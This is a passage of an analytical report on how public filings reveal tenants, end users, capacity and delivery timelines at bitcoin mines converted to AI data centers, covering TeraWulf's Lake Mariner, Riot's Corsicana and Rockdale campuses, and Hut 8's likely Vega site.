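| Role | Party | What the August 2025 filing shows |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Somerset Operating Company, LLC | Named |
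| Leaseholder | TeraWulf Brookings LLC, a TeraWulf company | Named |
| Owner of the building and landlord | Akela Data LLC, a TeraWulf subsidiary | Named |
| Tenant | Fluidstack USA I Inc. | Named |
| Guarantor | Google LLC | Named |
| Providers of property used in the halls | "Certain providers" | Mentioned, not named |
| End user | Unknown | Only indirect signs |

Somerset leases the land to Brookings, which sublets it to Akela. Akela leases the data center to Fluidstack. A government required to declare the site's "owner" could reasonably name Somerset, Akela or TeraWulf, so an outsider checking the declaration against the filings would need to know all three names.

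The "providers" are harder to identify. TeraWulf disclosed that Akela had signed two more agreements with them, covering property to be used in the halls. The providers can remedy a default by Fluidstack and, in some circumstances, take over its leases. They are probably the companies that supply or finance the computers, but that is an inference.

Two clauses suggest that Fluidstack had a large customer from the start. If Google takes over a lease, it must offer any "Fluidstack Strategic Customer" with equipment in the halls up to 12 months of continued access. The agreement defines such a customer as one whose contract with Fluidstack requires at least 200 MW. CB-3 and CB-4 together offered just over 200 MW, so one customer of that size would fill nearly all of both buildings. This clause could have been written for a customer Fluidstack only hoped to win. But another clause refers to a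 site access agreement that Fluidstack or an affiliate had signed, at about the same date, with "certain Colocation Parties", so someone other than Fluidstack apparently already expected to keep equipment there.

### How Google became visible

Google neither owns the site nor rents it. It appears in the filing only because of its backstop for Fluidstack's rent.

According to TeraWulf's summary in the 8-K, if Fluidstack stops paying or becomes insolvent, Google can either pay a termination fee or pay the overdue rent and become the tenant. The attached agreement lets Google pay the fee and leave only if the default comes after the first six years, or if the installed equipment could draw less than half of an agreed amount of power. Otherwise Google has to take over the lease. If Fluidstack has missed payments but is not insolvent, Google can also postpone the decision by paying the rent while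 Akela pursues Fluidstack for the money. If Google became the tenant, it would have some right to end the lease early, but the terms are in one of the omitted schedules.

TeraWulf's managers told analysts that the first $1.8 billion would provide about six years of protection, according to a summary of the August 2025 call (TeraWulf, 2025). At the average revenue of $370 million a year shown on the company's slides, that amount would cover just under five years. The six years may refer to the period in which Google cannot pay to end its commitment.

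The guarantee for each lease takes effect only when that lease begins, so most of Google's $3.2 billion in support was not in force at first. TeraWulf (2026) reported in its second-quarter results that completing CB-3 in early July had brought $600 million into force, a little under a fifth of the total, eleven months after the announcement.

In return, Google received warrants (rights to buy shares) for 73.5 million TeraWulf shares in all. The warrants for CB-3 and CB-4, dated 13 August 2025, let Google buy shares at one cent each. Google can exercise them from the start of the lease or the contract's completion deadline, whichever comes first, until August 2030. They carry no votes until Google exercises them. TeraWulf's figure of about 14% was therefore the stake Google would own after exercising all its warrants, and Google may not appear on a list of current shareholders.

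The parties had agreed to keep even the existence of the Google agreement confidential, except for disclosures that securities law required or made advisable. TeraWulf also had good reason to publicize Google's support, but the public might not have learned of the support if TeraWulf had not been a listed company.

The same pairing appears at other sites. Google backed $1.4 billion of Fluidstack's obligations at a site in Colorado City, Texas, owned by Cipher Mining, another listed miner, according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces $3 Billion in Contracted Revenue* (2025). It also backed $1.3 billion for a TeraWulf venture at Abernathy, Texas, bringing its announced backstops for Fluidstack in these two miners' deals to $5.9 billion in 2025. An observer could find that total only by combining the landlords' disclosures.

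Google's guarantee does not make it the end user. The agreement protects "Google Property", meaning any equipment in the halls that Google owns or later buys, so the parties thought Google might have hardware there, though they did not say it would.

### The end user remains an inference

TeraWulf's August 2025 slides listed Moonvalley, Character.AI, Poolside and Black Forest Labs as examples of Fluidstack's customers but did not connect any of them to Lake Mariner. TeraWulf also did not name an end user for the Fluidstack halls in its results for the second and third quarters of 2026.

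The strongest candidate for the company using the computers is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would spend $50 billion on American data centers built with Fluidstack, starting in Texas and New York, with sites opening during 2026. Fluidstack also announced the partnership, but neither company named a town or a landlord. Lake Mariner fits the description because it is in New York, Fluidstack is the tenant, and the halls were due in 2026. A single customer needing at least 200 MW would fit too.

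On the earnings call of 5 August 2026, TeraWulf's chief executive, Paul Prager, discussed a new lease that Anthropic had signed directly with TeraWulf for a campus in Hawesville, Kentucky. He said the agreement "expands our relationship with Anthropic" (TeraWulf, 2026), which implies that some relationship already existed. It could have been at Lake Mariner or at Abernathy, where Fluidstack was also the tenant, or Prager may have been speaking loosely.

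Anthropic is therefore probably the end user of at least part of Lake Mariner, but TeraWulf does not confirm this in these documents. Press coverage can make the link look firmer than it is. The full headline of The Block's *TeraWulf's bitcoin mining revenue falls 69% as HPC leasing surges* (2026) also mentions an "Anthropic buildout", but the article places Anthropic's lease in Kentucky, and the rent it reports came from New York.

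TeraWulf named Anthropic in Kentucky because Anthropic signed the lease, for about 401 MW over 20 years. Google is supporting the financing there as well. At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf's contract is with Fluidstack, so it met its duty to name the other party by naming Fluidstack. An end user named at one TeraWulf campus can therefore remain unconfirmed at another.

### What TeraWulf delivered

By the end of September 2026, TeraWulf was collecting rent on 102 MW of critical IT capacity at Lake Mariner. An earlier tenant, Core42, leased 60 MW of it, which leaves 42 MW for Fluidstack.

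| Building | Forecast in August 2025 | What happened by 6 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CB-3 | About 40 MW in the first half of 2026 | About 21 MW billing by 30 June, 42 MW by early July |
| CB-4 | By the end of 2026 | Nothing billing on 30 September; first rent expected in the fourth quarter |
| CB-5 | From the second half of 2026 | First delivery expected in early 2027 |

The CB-3 figures are differences between the totals TeraWulf reported. In its first-quarter release, TeraWulf (2026) reported 60 MW in operation on 31 March, all for Core42. The total was 81 MW on 30 June and 102 MW after CB-3 was complete. TeraWulf reported that CB-4 and CB-5 were still under construction, so the additional 42 MW must be CB-3.

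The lead time for Fluidstack was therefore between seven and a half and ten and a half months, from 14 August 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Core Scientific needed about twelve months for its first megawatt. The first 200 MW will take TeraWulf longer than the first 42 MW. It could still deliver the 200 MW by the end of December, about sixteen and a half months after the announcement, but only if nearly all of CB-4 opens in the fourth quarter.

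In its first-quarter release, TeraWulf described CB-4 and CB-5 as "on schedule for delivery and rent commencement in 2026". In the August release it wrote that CB-5 "remains targeted" for early 2027, wording that implied the date had not changed. Prager explained on the call that, after the end of June, the companies had amended some of the Fluidstack leases to add capacity, charge extra rent for changes the tenant had requested, and set new delivery dates for each hall. Nazar Khan, the chief technology officer, attributed the delay to a shortage of electricians and design changes during construction. TeraWulf had hired a second electrical contractor and expected to have about 1,000 electricians on site at the peak. The amendments also raised the Fluidstack total from about 360 MW to 378 MW, of which 42 MW has been delivered and 336 MW is under construction.

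CB-4 had a smaller delay that was easy to overlook. On the August call, Khan expected the first hall to earn rent in late September, though that morning's press release had promised only the second half of 2026. September ended with no rent from CB-4, and in November TeraWulf (2026) reported that the building "remains on track" for the fourth quarter. The building was still within the release's schedule, but it had missed the date Khan gave on the call. As with Core Scientific, the spoken forecast was more precise and therefore harder to meet.

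According to Khan, TeraWulf tests each hall in stages. The customer starts bringing in its server racks at the third stage, when individual systems first run on live power. The hall counts as delivered and starts earning rent after the fourth. Some computers should therefore be inside before rent begins, so billing at Lake Mariner is fairly good evidence that a tenant has installed hardware, though not that anyone is training a model on it.

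Estimating capacity from revenue works less well here than it did for Core Scientific. The leases average about $1.85 million a year for each critical megawatt. At that rate, TeraWulf's lease revenue implies an average of 45 MW in the first quarter of 2026, 69 MW in the second and 136 MW in the third. The first two estimates are plausible, but the last is about 33% too high, since the company had only 102 MW. The tenant pays for its electricity on top of rent, and the amended leases added charges, so either could account for the excess. TeraWulf publishes its billing capacity, so readers can use that figure instead of an estimate.

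### Core42 and foreign users

Core42, the cloud and AI infrastructure company of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, became Lake Mariner's first AI tenant in December 2024, when TeraWulf announced Core42's leases. In its third-quarter 2025 results, TeraWulf (2025) put the leases at 72.5 MW and about $1.1 billion over ten years. The 72.5 MW is gross capacity, equivalent to 60 MW of critical IT load.

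In August 2025 TeraWulf (2025) expected to deliver all 60 MW that year. The first halls, a small one called WULF Den and the building CB-1, began earning rent in the third quarter, a lead time of six to nine months. On its November call, TeraWulf (2025) expected the last building, CB-2, around the end of the year, depending on the tenant's fit-out. The full 60 MW was operating by the end of March 2026. First-quarter lease revenue was $21.0 million, compared with about $27.5 million for a full quarter's rent, so CB-2 may have opened partway through the quarter.

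TeraWulf's cash-flow statement for the first half of 2025 shows a $90 million increase in deferred rent, which is rent received before the landlord has earned it. TeraWulf had no lease revenue in that period and Fluidstack had not yet signed, so the money, nearly ten months' rent, almost certainly came from Core42. Tenants often pay little before a hall opens, but when one pays in advance, a quarterly report can show the payment well before the landlord bills for any capacity.

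The disclosure is useful to an observer interested in foreign users because it gives the name, site and size of a foreign-owned tenant in the United States. If states declared only the data centers on their own territory, the United Arab Emirates would have no reason to list a building in New York, and the United States might list it as an American data center under TeraWulf's name. The 60 MW controlled by an Abu Dhabi group would not stand out in either country's list unless the declarations also had to identify tenants and end users. Export records for AI chips would not help much, because these chips stay in the United States.

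Core42 is a cloud provider, however, and can rent the computers to others. The filings show foreign control of the lease, which is weaker evidence than foreign use. They do not show whether Core42's customers are in Abu Dhabi, the United States or elsewhere.

### Does a new building count as a conversion?

TeraWulf built new halls for Fluidstack and kept mining next to them. On 30 September 2025 it had 245 MW of mining capacity running at Lake Mariner, alongside 22.5 MW of AI capacity. Someone comparing aerial photographs could reasonably have called the construction next to the mine an expansion.

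The power figures suggest a conversion. In August 2025 an analyst asked whether the Fluidstack leases would take electricity from mining, and TeraWulf (2025) replied that nearly 200 MW was available at the site, with perhaps 250 MW more within 18 months. The first figure fits the slides, which show 500 MW at the site, with 245 MW for mining and 72.5 MW for Core42, leaving 182.5 MW. But the first two Fluidstack leases needed about 250 MW from the grid, and all three needed about 450 MW. Adding Core42 brings the total to about 522.5 MW, more than the whole site had, even without any mining.

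TeraWulf could keep all its mines only if regulators approved an additional 250 MW, and even then the total would be slightly over 750 MW. The sum is approximate because these are gross design figures and a miner can switch off when the halls are busiest. Still, by 18 August 2025 the figures were enough to show that most of the mining would probably have to shut down. A year later, TeraWulf was still seeking the additional 250 MW.

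The company's later reports support this reading. By August 2026, TeraWulf stated in its standard company description that portions of the mining infrastructure at Lake Mariner "are being repurposed to support contracted HPC development" (HPC, high-performance computing, is its term for AI hosting). Mining revenue fell from $43.4 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $13.2 million a year later, though a lower bitcoin price or more competition from other miners would also reduce it. TeraWulf also wrote down $25.7 million of property and equipment in the first quarter of 2026, but its summary accounts do not identify which assets lost value.

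Lake Mariner counts as a conversion because AI halls are taking over the mine's land and power, even where they do not reuse its sheds. An outsider checking whether a site is being converted can learn more from its power budget than from the age of its buildings.

In October 2025 TeraWulf formed a joint venture with Fluidstack to build a 168 MW campus at Abernathy. The tenant, the landlord's parent and the guarantor were the same as at Lake Mariner, and TeraWulf (2025) valued the 25-year lease at about $9.5 billion. But TeraWulf presented Abernathy as a new campus, with no mine to replace, so it should be counted as an AI site but not as a conversion, even though a search for "bitcoin miner signs AI lease" would return both Abernathy and Lake Mariner.

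TeraWulf's accounts also contained less detail about Abernathy. Although TeraWulf held 50.1% of the venture, it did not combine the venture's figures with its own, and its balance sheet on 30 June 2026 showed the stake as a single line of $424 million. It sold the stake in the third quarter for about $530 million. TeraWulf no longer has a reason to report the campus's progress in its quarterly results, and if the new owner is a private company, the public record of construction may stop before the first hall opens.

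## Riot at Corsicana: the tenant named in the quarterly report but not in the press release

At Lake Mariner, outsiders had to infer the end user from scattered clues, but at Corsicana, Texas, the tenant was apparently named in a company filing. Riot Platforms, a US-listed miner with large sites at Corsicana and Rockdale, announced on 4 November 2026 that it had leased its whole Corsicana campus to one tenant for 15 years. In the press release, Riot Platforms (2026) called the tenant "a leading Frontier AI Lab". Riot also filed its quarterly report (10-Q) that day, according to the filing list kept by Equibles (2026), and press reports say that Riot names Anthropic as the tenant there.

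The lease covers 910 MW of critical IT capacity, about 50% more than CoreWeave has leased from Core Scientific. Riot put its value at about $28 billion over the initial term, or $54 billion if the tenant uses both five-year extension options.

### Two documents on the same day

Riot did not have to name the tenant in its press release, since a results release need not name a customer. A 10-Q has to name the parties if the company uses it, instead of a separate 8-K, to report a material contract signed in the previous four business days. This is the most likely reason the two documents differ, but it applies only if Riot signed the lease on or after 29 October. Equibles lists no separate 8-K for the lease, which is consistent with this explanation, though its list omits at least one other Riot filing.

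This is a guess, but Riot may also have promised the tenant confidentiality except where securities law requires disclosure, as TeraWulf and Google agreed at Lake Mariner.

Anyone relying on the tenant's name should check its exact wording in the 10-Q, either under "Other Information" or in the note on events after the quarter ended. Tenants often sign through subsidiaries, whose names may not match those in other records.

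### The same lab at Rockdale

In the November release, Riot described the Corsicana tenant as "the same Frontier AI Lab" that had leased 191 MW at Rockdale earlier in the year. If the 10-Q names Anthropic, the two documents together identify the tenant at both sites.

Riot had announced the Rockdale lease on 10 August. The lease runs for 20 years and is worth about $9.1 billion, according to the second-quarter release, which again identified the tenant only as a "leading frontier AI lab" (Riot Platforms, 2026). Bloomberg named Anthropic as the tenant within hours, citing people familiar with the matter, according to Asianet Newsable's *RIOT Stock Jumps Overnight After Report Names Anthropic As ‘Mystery’ Cloud Customer* (2026). Neither company commented to Bloomberg, according to finanzen.net's *Riot-Platforms-Aktie schließt höher nach 9,1-Milliarden-Deal mit Anthropic* (2026). More than a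 month later, IBTimes Australia's *Riot Platforms Shares Climb 3.81%* still relied on Bloomberg's unnamed sources for the name.

Riot may have officially named the tenant before November. Blarkad's *Riot Platforms, Inc* (2026), another list of filings, shows two 8-Ks for events on 10 August, one filed that day and one on 14 August, the last day for reporting a contract signed on the 10th. The list does not give their subjects, but the later one may concern the lease, the loan Riot arranged for it, or both. If Riot reported the lease under Item 1.01, it should have named the tenant, and the September coverage would show only that reporters had not opened the filing.

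Riot did name its first Rockdale tenant, the chip maker AMD, in its announcement of 16 January 2026, *Riot Announces Fee Simple Acquisition of Land and First Data Center Lease*. Equibles lists that day's 8-K under "Other events", a category that doesn't require naming the tenant, so Riot probably named AMD by choice.

The AMD lease also shows that a short lead time can be misleading. AMD was using the site in January, the month the lease was announced, and Riot had data center revenue in the first quarter. Riot could hardly have prepared the space in two weeks, so work must have begun before the public knew of a tenant. The lead time was under three months because Riot disclosed the contract late.

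### What readers could have known about Corsicana

Riot built Corsicana as a bitcoin mine. In January 2025 it halted a planned 600 MW mining expansion there and began formally evaluating AI uses for that power. The site had 1,000 MW of approved utility capacity, so readers knew from then on that more than half of it might go to AI.

| Date | What Riot disclosed | What a reader could conclude |
|---|---|---|
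| January 2025 | Evaluation of AI uses; mining expansion halted | About 600 MW might go to AI |
| 30 October 2025 | First two data center buildings, 112 MW; design for the whole site | Riot meant to replace the mine eventually |
| March 2026 | About 900 acres of land in and around the site | Riot had room to use all the power for data centers |
| 30 April 2026 | New design for 756 MW | The likely size of the campus |
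| 10 August 2026 | Non-binding letter of intent with one tenant for the whole site | A large lease was likely, with an unknown tenant |
| 4 November 2026 | Signed lease for 910 MW | The tenant, if the reader opened the 10-Q, and the delivery dates |

The clearest early sign of conversion at Corsicana came in October 2025, when Riot announced a campus design that would "transform the entire site for data center development" (Riot Platforms, 2025). Chief executive Jason Les told analysts that Riot eventually wanted the whole site to be a one-gigawatt data center campus (Cointelegraph, 2025). Riot had no tenant for it yet, and analysts still expected mining to bring in $590 million of the company's $662 million revenue in 2025 (S&P Global, 2025).

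The first two buildings were weaker evidence than they looked. By April, Riot had replaced their design with a larger one of 168 MW per building, according to MarketBeat's *Riot Platforms Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Under the November lease, the tenant would install modular units itself. Riot did not say in its release what would happen to the buildings it had started, so an observer should not add their 112 MW to the 910 MW.

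In August, Les disclosed the letter of intent in his opening remarks on Riot Platforms' second-quarter call (2026), but that day's press release did not mention it. He also said he expected the Rockdale lease to begin "a long and significant partnership". From that remark and Bloomberg's report, a reader could have guessed that Anthropic was the Corsicana tenant too, but Les had mentioned a broad field of prospective tenants.

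Riot's shift to data centers showed in its balance sheet but not in its bitcoin output. The company mined 1,637 coins in the third quarter of 2026, 16% more than a year earlier. Over the same twelve months its holdings fell from 19,287 bitcoin to 2,418 as it sold coins, mainly to pay for data centers. Riot also changed its standard company description, as Core Scientific did. In August it still described itself as a specialist in data centers and "bitcoin mining applications", and in November it dropped mining from that phrase.

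### Why 756 MW became 910 MW

Riot added 154 MW of critical IT capacity between April and November without announcing any more grid power. According to Zacks' *RIOT Q3 Earnings Call Highlights $38B in AI Data Center Leases* (2026), Les told analysts that dividing the campus among several tenants would have made it harder to run and reduced the capacity Riot could lease.

If the site still has 1,000 MW of utility capacity, the new figure works out to 1.10 MW from the grid for each critical megawatt, compared with 1.25 in TeraWulf's first two Fluidstack leases. That leaves 90 MW for cooling and electrical losses. Applying TeraWulf's ratio to the same site would have given an estimate of 800 MW. The tenant may have a very efficient design, or the companies may count critical capacity differently.

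Riot owned about 900 acres at Corsicana by March, but the lease covers a single parcel of 332 acres. That equals the 265 acres of the original mining site plus the 67 acres next to it that Riot bought in 2025, so the tenant is very probably leasing the land the mine stands on.

### What the tenant gets, and when

The Corsicana contract is a powered-land lease. Riot prepares the ground, builds the electrical works and hands over "powered pads", which are plots with a power supply ready to connect. The tenant buys, installs, owns and runs the modular computing units on them. The lease is also "triple-net", meaning the tenant pays operating costs such as taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of rent.

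At Rockdale, by contrast, Riot is building a complete data center to the same lab's design. It expects to deliver 96 MW there in December 2027 and the rest by June 2028. The Corsicana schedule looks faster, but its dates are for pads rather than a complete data center.

| Corsicana phase | Riot's delivery date | Latest start of rent if Riot delivers on time |
|---|---|---|
| 400 MW | September 2027 | November 2027 |
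| 200 MW | January 2028 | March 2028 |
| 310 MW | July 2028 | September 2028 |

On this schedule the lead time would be ten to thirteen months. Core Scientific took about twelve months to deliver its first few megawatts to CoreWeave, but it was delivering finished halls.

Riot gave no closing date for the mine in its release, though mining could start winding down in summer 2027, before the first handover. The mine has used about 400 MW of the site's power. At the 1.10 ratio, the first two phases need about 660 MW, so Riot would have to cut the mine's power by early 2028 even if the mine's buildings could stay in place until then. The last phase needs nearly all of the site's remaining power.

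### What is still unsettled

Riot had signed the lease but had not yet arranged the project debt when it announced the deal. It estimated the total cost at about $5.5 billion, or $6 million per critical megawatt. Of that $6 million, about $2 million pays for site work and electrical equipment. The other $4 million reimburses the tenant after each phase is delivered and the tenant is paying rent on it.

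Riot hopes to borrow between $4.4 billion and $4.9 billion against the project, according to Zacks, and lenders would have no claim on the company's other assets. If Riot cannot borrow on comparable market terms, the tenant will cover the reimbursements itself and recover the money through lower rent, at an implied interest rate of 12%.

This fallback protects Riot only in part. The reimbursements come to about $3.6 billion, so the planned debt would also cover much of the site work. If the tenant had to step in, Riot would still need about $1.8 billion for its own share, nearly twice the $950.2 million in cash and bitcoin it held at the end of September. Riot expects to pay its contribution from existing funds and does not currently anticipate selling new shares, but that plan appears to depend on the debt.

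Rockdale's long-term financing is incomplete too. Morgan Stanley provided a $573 million interim loan in August while Riot worked to finalise an "investment-grade credit backstop". Riot reported no progress on it in its November release. It has not named the guarantor, which could be another large company, as at Lake Mariner.

Riot also faces political risk. Asianet Newsable reported that the broker Bernstein cut its price targets for Riot and several other miners on the day of the announcement. Bernstein cited the Democratic win in Texas and expected a pause in data center development to continue.

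### What Riot will be able to report

Riot's future reports on Corsicana will mainly describe land and electrical works. Rent on each phase starts no later than 60 days after Riot delivers the pads, and the tenant owes rent on the full 910 MW regardless of how much it uses. At Lake Mariner, tenants bring in server racks before rent begins, so billing suggests that computers are present. At Corsicana, Riot could bill for 400 MW while some or all of the pads are empty, so the billed capacity would show only how much space the tenant controls.

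Readers will not be able to tell prepared ground from a working data center by revenue either. The average rent at Corsicana is about $2.0 million a year per critical megawatt, only about a sixth less than at Rockdale, where Riot supplies the whole building. Part of the Corsicana rent in effect repays the $4 million per megawatt that Riot will reimburse to the tenant. Estimating capacity from rent, as the Core Scientific figures allow, would still give a reasonable number of megawatts.

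Construction delays will be harder to follow. Riot's quarterly reports should show rent starting late if it finishes the pads late. But if the tenant receives its units late, or installs only half of them, Riot still collects the full rent and may have nothing material to report to shareholders. Riot's capital spending will cover the site work and the reimbursements, but not the computers. Even a listed tenant would rarely report on one site in that much detail.

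Electricity data could fill part of the gap. Riot will keep the high- and medium-voltage equipment and pass power costs on to the tenant, so it should know roughly how much power the site uses. If it records those charges as revenue, a rise in them would be better evidence than rent that computers are running. Riot already reports variable lease revenue ($0.5 million in the third quarter of 2026) separately from AMD's base rent. But it expects about 99% of Corsicana's rent to remain after operating costs, which suggests it leaves the tenant's electricity out of that calculation, and it may not show the charges separately in its accounts. No SEC form specifically requires Riot to publish a site's power use, and in 2024 it joined a lawsuit that stopped a federal survey of miners' electricity consumption.

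## Hut 8 and American Bitcoin: finding an unnamed site from a second company's filing

Riot named the site in its Corsicana press release but not the tenant. On 1 December 2026 another miner, Hut 8, announced an AI lease without naming the site or the tenant. Its subsidiary American Bitcoin reported a separate agreement the same day, and an outsider can use the two documents together to make a good guess at the site.

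Hut 8 is listed in New York and Toronto. In 2025, together with Eric Trump and Donald Trump Jr., it moved most of its bitcoin mining into American Bitcoin, which then listed its own shares. According to Protos, Hut 8 controls about 80% of American Bitcoin's votes, and Hut 8's chief executive, Asher Genoot, is also American Bitcoin's executive chairman. American Bitcoin owns mining machines but has relied on Hut 8 for places to run them.

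### What Hut 8 announced

In its press release, Hut 8 described an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease with "a developer of frontier AI models". The lease uses about 200 MW of utility capacity that is already connected and powered, and Hut 8 aims to finish construction in the second quarter of 2027. The company expects about $400 million a year in net operating income (rent less property costs the tenant does not repay). It gave no figure for critical IT capacity.

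Hut 8 did not name the site in its account of the deal, as Coin Insider's *Hut 8 Signs $7.2 Billion AI Data Center Lease* also noted. It had disclosed more about its earlier leases. The first, in December 2025, was with Fluidstack at River Bend in Louisiana, with a Google backstop and Anthropic as the AI company it would support, according to The Block's *Hut 8 signs 18-year, $7.2 billion data center lease* (2026). In May, Hut 8 leased the first part of its Beacon Point campus in Texas, naming the campus but keeping the tenant confidential (Hut 8, 2026).

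An 8-K might include the tenant's name, though it doesn't have to identify the site. If Hut 8 signed the lease on 1 December and it falls under Item 1.01, the filing is due by 7 December.

### What American Bitcoin disclosed

American Bitcoin signed a buyout agreement with Hut 8's subsidiaries on Friday 27 November and reported it to the SEC the following Tuesday, two business days before the deadline. Under the terms described in Coin Insider's *American Bitcoin Agrees to Up to $460.7 Million Buyout With Hut 8*, Hut 8's subsidiaries can choose to reclaim any of four mining sites by sending a removal notice. American Bitcoin must then use its "reasonable best efforts" to clear its machines within 30 days, and must finish within 45 unless both sides agree to extend.

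American Bitcoin is guaranteed $25 million and could receive up to about $435.7 million more, depending on which sites Hut 8 reclaims. The capacities in the table come from Hut 8's website, and the locations come from CoinGape's *American Bitcoin Inks $460M Mining Site Monetization Deal With Hut 8*.

| Site | Location | Utility capacity | Payment if vacated | Payment per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
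| Vega | Amarillo, Texas | 205 MW | $243.4 million | $1.19 million |
| Salt Creek | Orla, Texas | 63 MW | $74.8 million | $1.19 million |
| Medicine Hat | Alberta, Canada | 67 MW | $67.7 million | $1.01 million |
| Drumheller | Alberta, Canada | 42 MW | $49.9 million | $1.19 million |

Hut 8's subsidiaries sent the first removal notice, covering about 200 MW, on the day they signed the agreement. American Bitcoin has to clear that space by 11 January 2027 unless the two sides extend the deadline.

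### The notice is for Vega

The passage about the removal notice that Protos quotes from American Bitcoin's 8-K gives a capacity and a payment but doesn't name the site. American Bitcoin expects to receive about $243.4 million once it has cleared the space, the same amount listed for Vega. The other three payments total only $192.4 million, so no combination of them could reach that figure, and adding any of them to Vega's would exceed it.

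The capacity figures support the same conclusion. Salt Creek, Medicine Hat and Drumheller have 172 MW between them, less than the notice covers. Three of the four payments also work out at the same price per megawatt, so the companies evidently based the payments on capacity. At that price, $243.4 million corresponds to 205 MW.

The machines' computing power is a separate check on the site's identity. The notice covers about 14.9 exahashes per second (EH/s), or 14.9 billion billion attempts at the bitcoin calculation each second. When Hut 8 (2025) switched on Vega, it planned to fill the building with 17,280 machines from the Chinese manufacturer Bitmain, each capable of up to 860 trillion attempts a second, for a total of 14.86 EH/s. TheEnergyMag's *American Bitcoin Secured Bitmain Miners at Implied 44% Discount Using BTC Collateral* (2026) gives the same total for the purchase agreement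 that American Bitcoin took over from Hut 8.

The notice is almost certainly for Vega, because the money, capacity and machines all match. Protos called this "very likely", which is, if anything, too cautious.

A single matching number would be much weaker evidence, and the same filing has an example. American Bitcoin owns about 28.1 EH/s of machines. It is removing 14.9 EH/s and expects to keep running 10.1 EH/s under its existing arrangements with Hut 8, which leaves 3.1 EH/s unexplained. The gap seems more likely to come from Alpha, a 50 MW site in Niagara Falls, New York, than from Drumheller. Alpha is outside the buyout and American Bitcoin's hosting arrangements there expire on 31 December, while Hut 8 had sent no notice for Drumheller. But *American Bitcoin purchases 3.05 EH/s for Hut 8's reactivated Drumheller site* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company bought 3.05 EH/s of machines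 for Drumheller in March 2026, so a reader who relied on the matching number alone might conclude that Drumheller has stopped mining.

### The lease is probably for Vega too

Linking the lease to Vega is harder because nothing in the two companies' disclosures ties the AI tenant to a particular building. The capacities match, but "about 200 MW" is a round number that could describe several sites or combinations of sites. The obvious test is whether Hut 8's other powered sites could also account for that capacity.

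| Candidate | Utility capacity | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Vega | 205 MW | None apparent, but Hut 8 has not named it |
| Two sites in West Texas | Up to 230 MW | Hut 8 had not completed the purchase by 4 November, and final power approvals were pending |
| King Mountain, Texas | 280 MW | Hut 8 owns only half |
| Medicine Hat, Salt Creek, Alpha and Drumheller together | 222 MW | Four separate sites in two countries, and Hut 8 had sent no removal notice for the three in the buyout |
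| River Bend and Beacon Point | 330 MW and 1,000 MW | Hut 8 counts both separately from the new 200 MW |

The West Texas sites are the strongest alternative candidates. In its third-quarter results, Hut 8 (2026) described them as energized and said it was buying them out of bankruptcy from affiliates of Poolin, a mining company, for up to $180 million. It expected to complete the purchase as early as the fourth quarter, so it could have owned them by 1 December. But they would reach 230 MW only after further approvals and construction, whereas the lease uses 200 MW that is already live. Hut 8 also wrote that the tenant might take more space at "other Hut 8 sites", which suggests that the first 200 MW is all at one site.

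King Mountain has enough power, and its owners could lease out part of it. The mine was still busy in the third quarter, when the joint venture earned $26.9 million from hosting. Hut 8 plans to use one of its own project subsidiaries as the landlord and did not mention a partner in the lease announcement, although a joint venture partner would normally expect a share of the rent.

The timing is stronger evidence for Vega than the capacity is. American Bitcoin has to be out by 11 January, and Hut 8 wants the AI halls finished by the end of June, less than six months later. Core Scientific took about a year to deliver its first few megawatts to CoreWeave. Hut 8's target is plausible only if the tenant can use much of what is already there, and Vega suits AI unusually well for a mine. It already pipes liquid coolant to the chips and can power racks of up to 180 kilowatts, more than the 120 kilowatts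 Hut 8 gives for Nvidia's Blackwell systems. When the site opened in June 2025, a Hut 8 executive called its design "particularly relevant for AI training". If the lease is for Vega, this would be a rare conversion that reuses the mining building.

Hut 8 also left hints in the December release. To show that it can build quickly, the company described an unnamed mining facility that it had brought online within a year of buying it, with liquid cooling of its own design. This facility is Vega, and although Hut 8 did not call it the site of the lease, the release's risk warnings include the difficulty of "transitioning and upgrading existing ASIC infrastructure" (ASICs are the specialised chips in mining machines).

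The rent is weaker evidence that the site is Vega. Hut 8 expects about $2.0 million a year for each megawatt of utility capacity, against $1.3 million in the first Beacon Point lease. The new lease is longer, and its rent rises by 3% a year, but that explains only a small part of the gap. At Beacon Point, 500 MW from the grid supplies 352 MW of critical IT capacity. At that ratio, the new lease's 200 MW would supply about 141 MW, and the tenant would be paying $2.8 million a year for each, more than CoreWeave, Fluidstack or Riot's AI tenant agreed to pay. As a mine, Vega was designed to use only 6% more power than its computers. If an AI hall there needed as little extra power, 200 MW would supply about 189 MW at $2.1 million each, much closer to the other leases. But the rent might also be high because the customer is in a hurry and will pay more for power that is available now.

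A landlord does not normally pay a struggling customer $243 million to leave within six weeks unless it has another use for the space. Bitcoin lost about 24% of its value in November and mining margins were very thin, but American Bitcoin's difficulties alone probably don't explain why Hut 8 would pay to clear Vega. Hut 8 has moved capacity away from American Bitcoin before, at Beacon Point, which it originally planned for its subsidiary's machines and then switched to AI.

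Overall, there is perhaps a 90% chance that the lease is for Vega. An analyst quoted in Bloomberg's *Trump family-backed American Bitcoin to receive up to $460 million* also linked the lease to the capacity Hut 8 was paying to free up, but he was interpreting the same two announcements, so his view adds little to the evidence.

### What would confirm the site

The coverage of 1 December does not confirm the site. The first place to look is the investor presentation that Hut 8 published with the lease, followed by any 8-K. If neither names the site, the next good place is Hut 8's annual results, which it published on 25 February this year. Hut 8 breaks down its capacity under construction by campus, so the annual results should eventually list the new 200 MW under a name.

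American Bitcoin's later reports can confirm only that it left Vega. CoinGape reports that Hut 8 will pay it nearly $14 million on removal, followed by 36 monthly instalments of about $6.4 million. The instalments start in February if American Bitcoin finishes in December, or in March if it finishes by the January deadline. At first it will receive less than the full instalments in cash, because half of each goes towards the roughly $81.3 million it owes Hut 8's companies, up to an annual limit. Hut 8 may pay the instalments early at a discount.

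Local records could link the AI work to the building. Texas requires owners to register most commercial construction projects of $50,000 or more with a state agency, which publishes their addresses. An air permit for large diesel generators at Vega would also be a strong sign, since Hut 8 built the mine to the lowest standard of backup. The lack of a permit would prove little, because the tenant may accept the same standard. Hut 8 is buying the West Texas sites through a court-supervised sale, so the bankruptcy court's docket may show when the purchase closed. If it closed after 1 December, the strongest alternative explanation would be much less plausible.

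Aerial images would be less useful at Vega than at most mines because all of its machines are in one building. Pictures would show nothing of their removal except some trucks. New cooling equipment or generators beside the building would be better evidence of a conversion, although a photograph could not identify the tenant.

### Why the match was possible, and what a private miner would have changed

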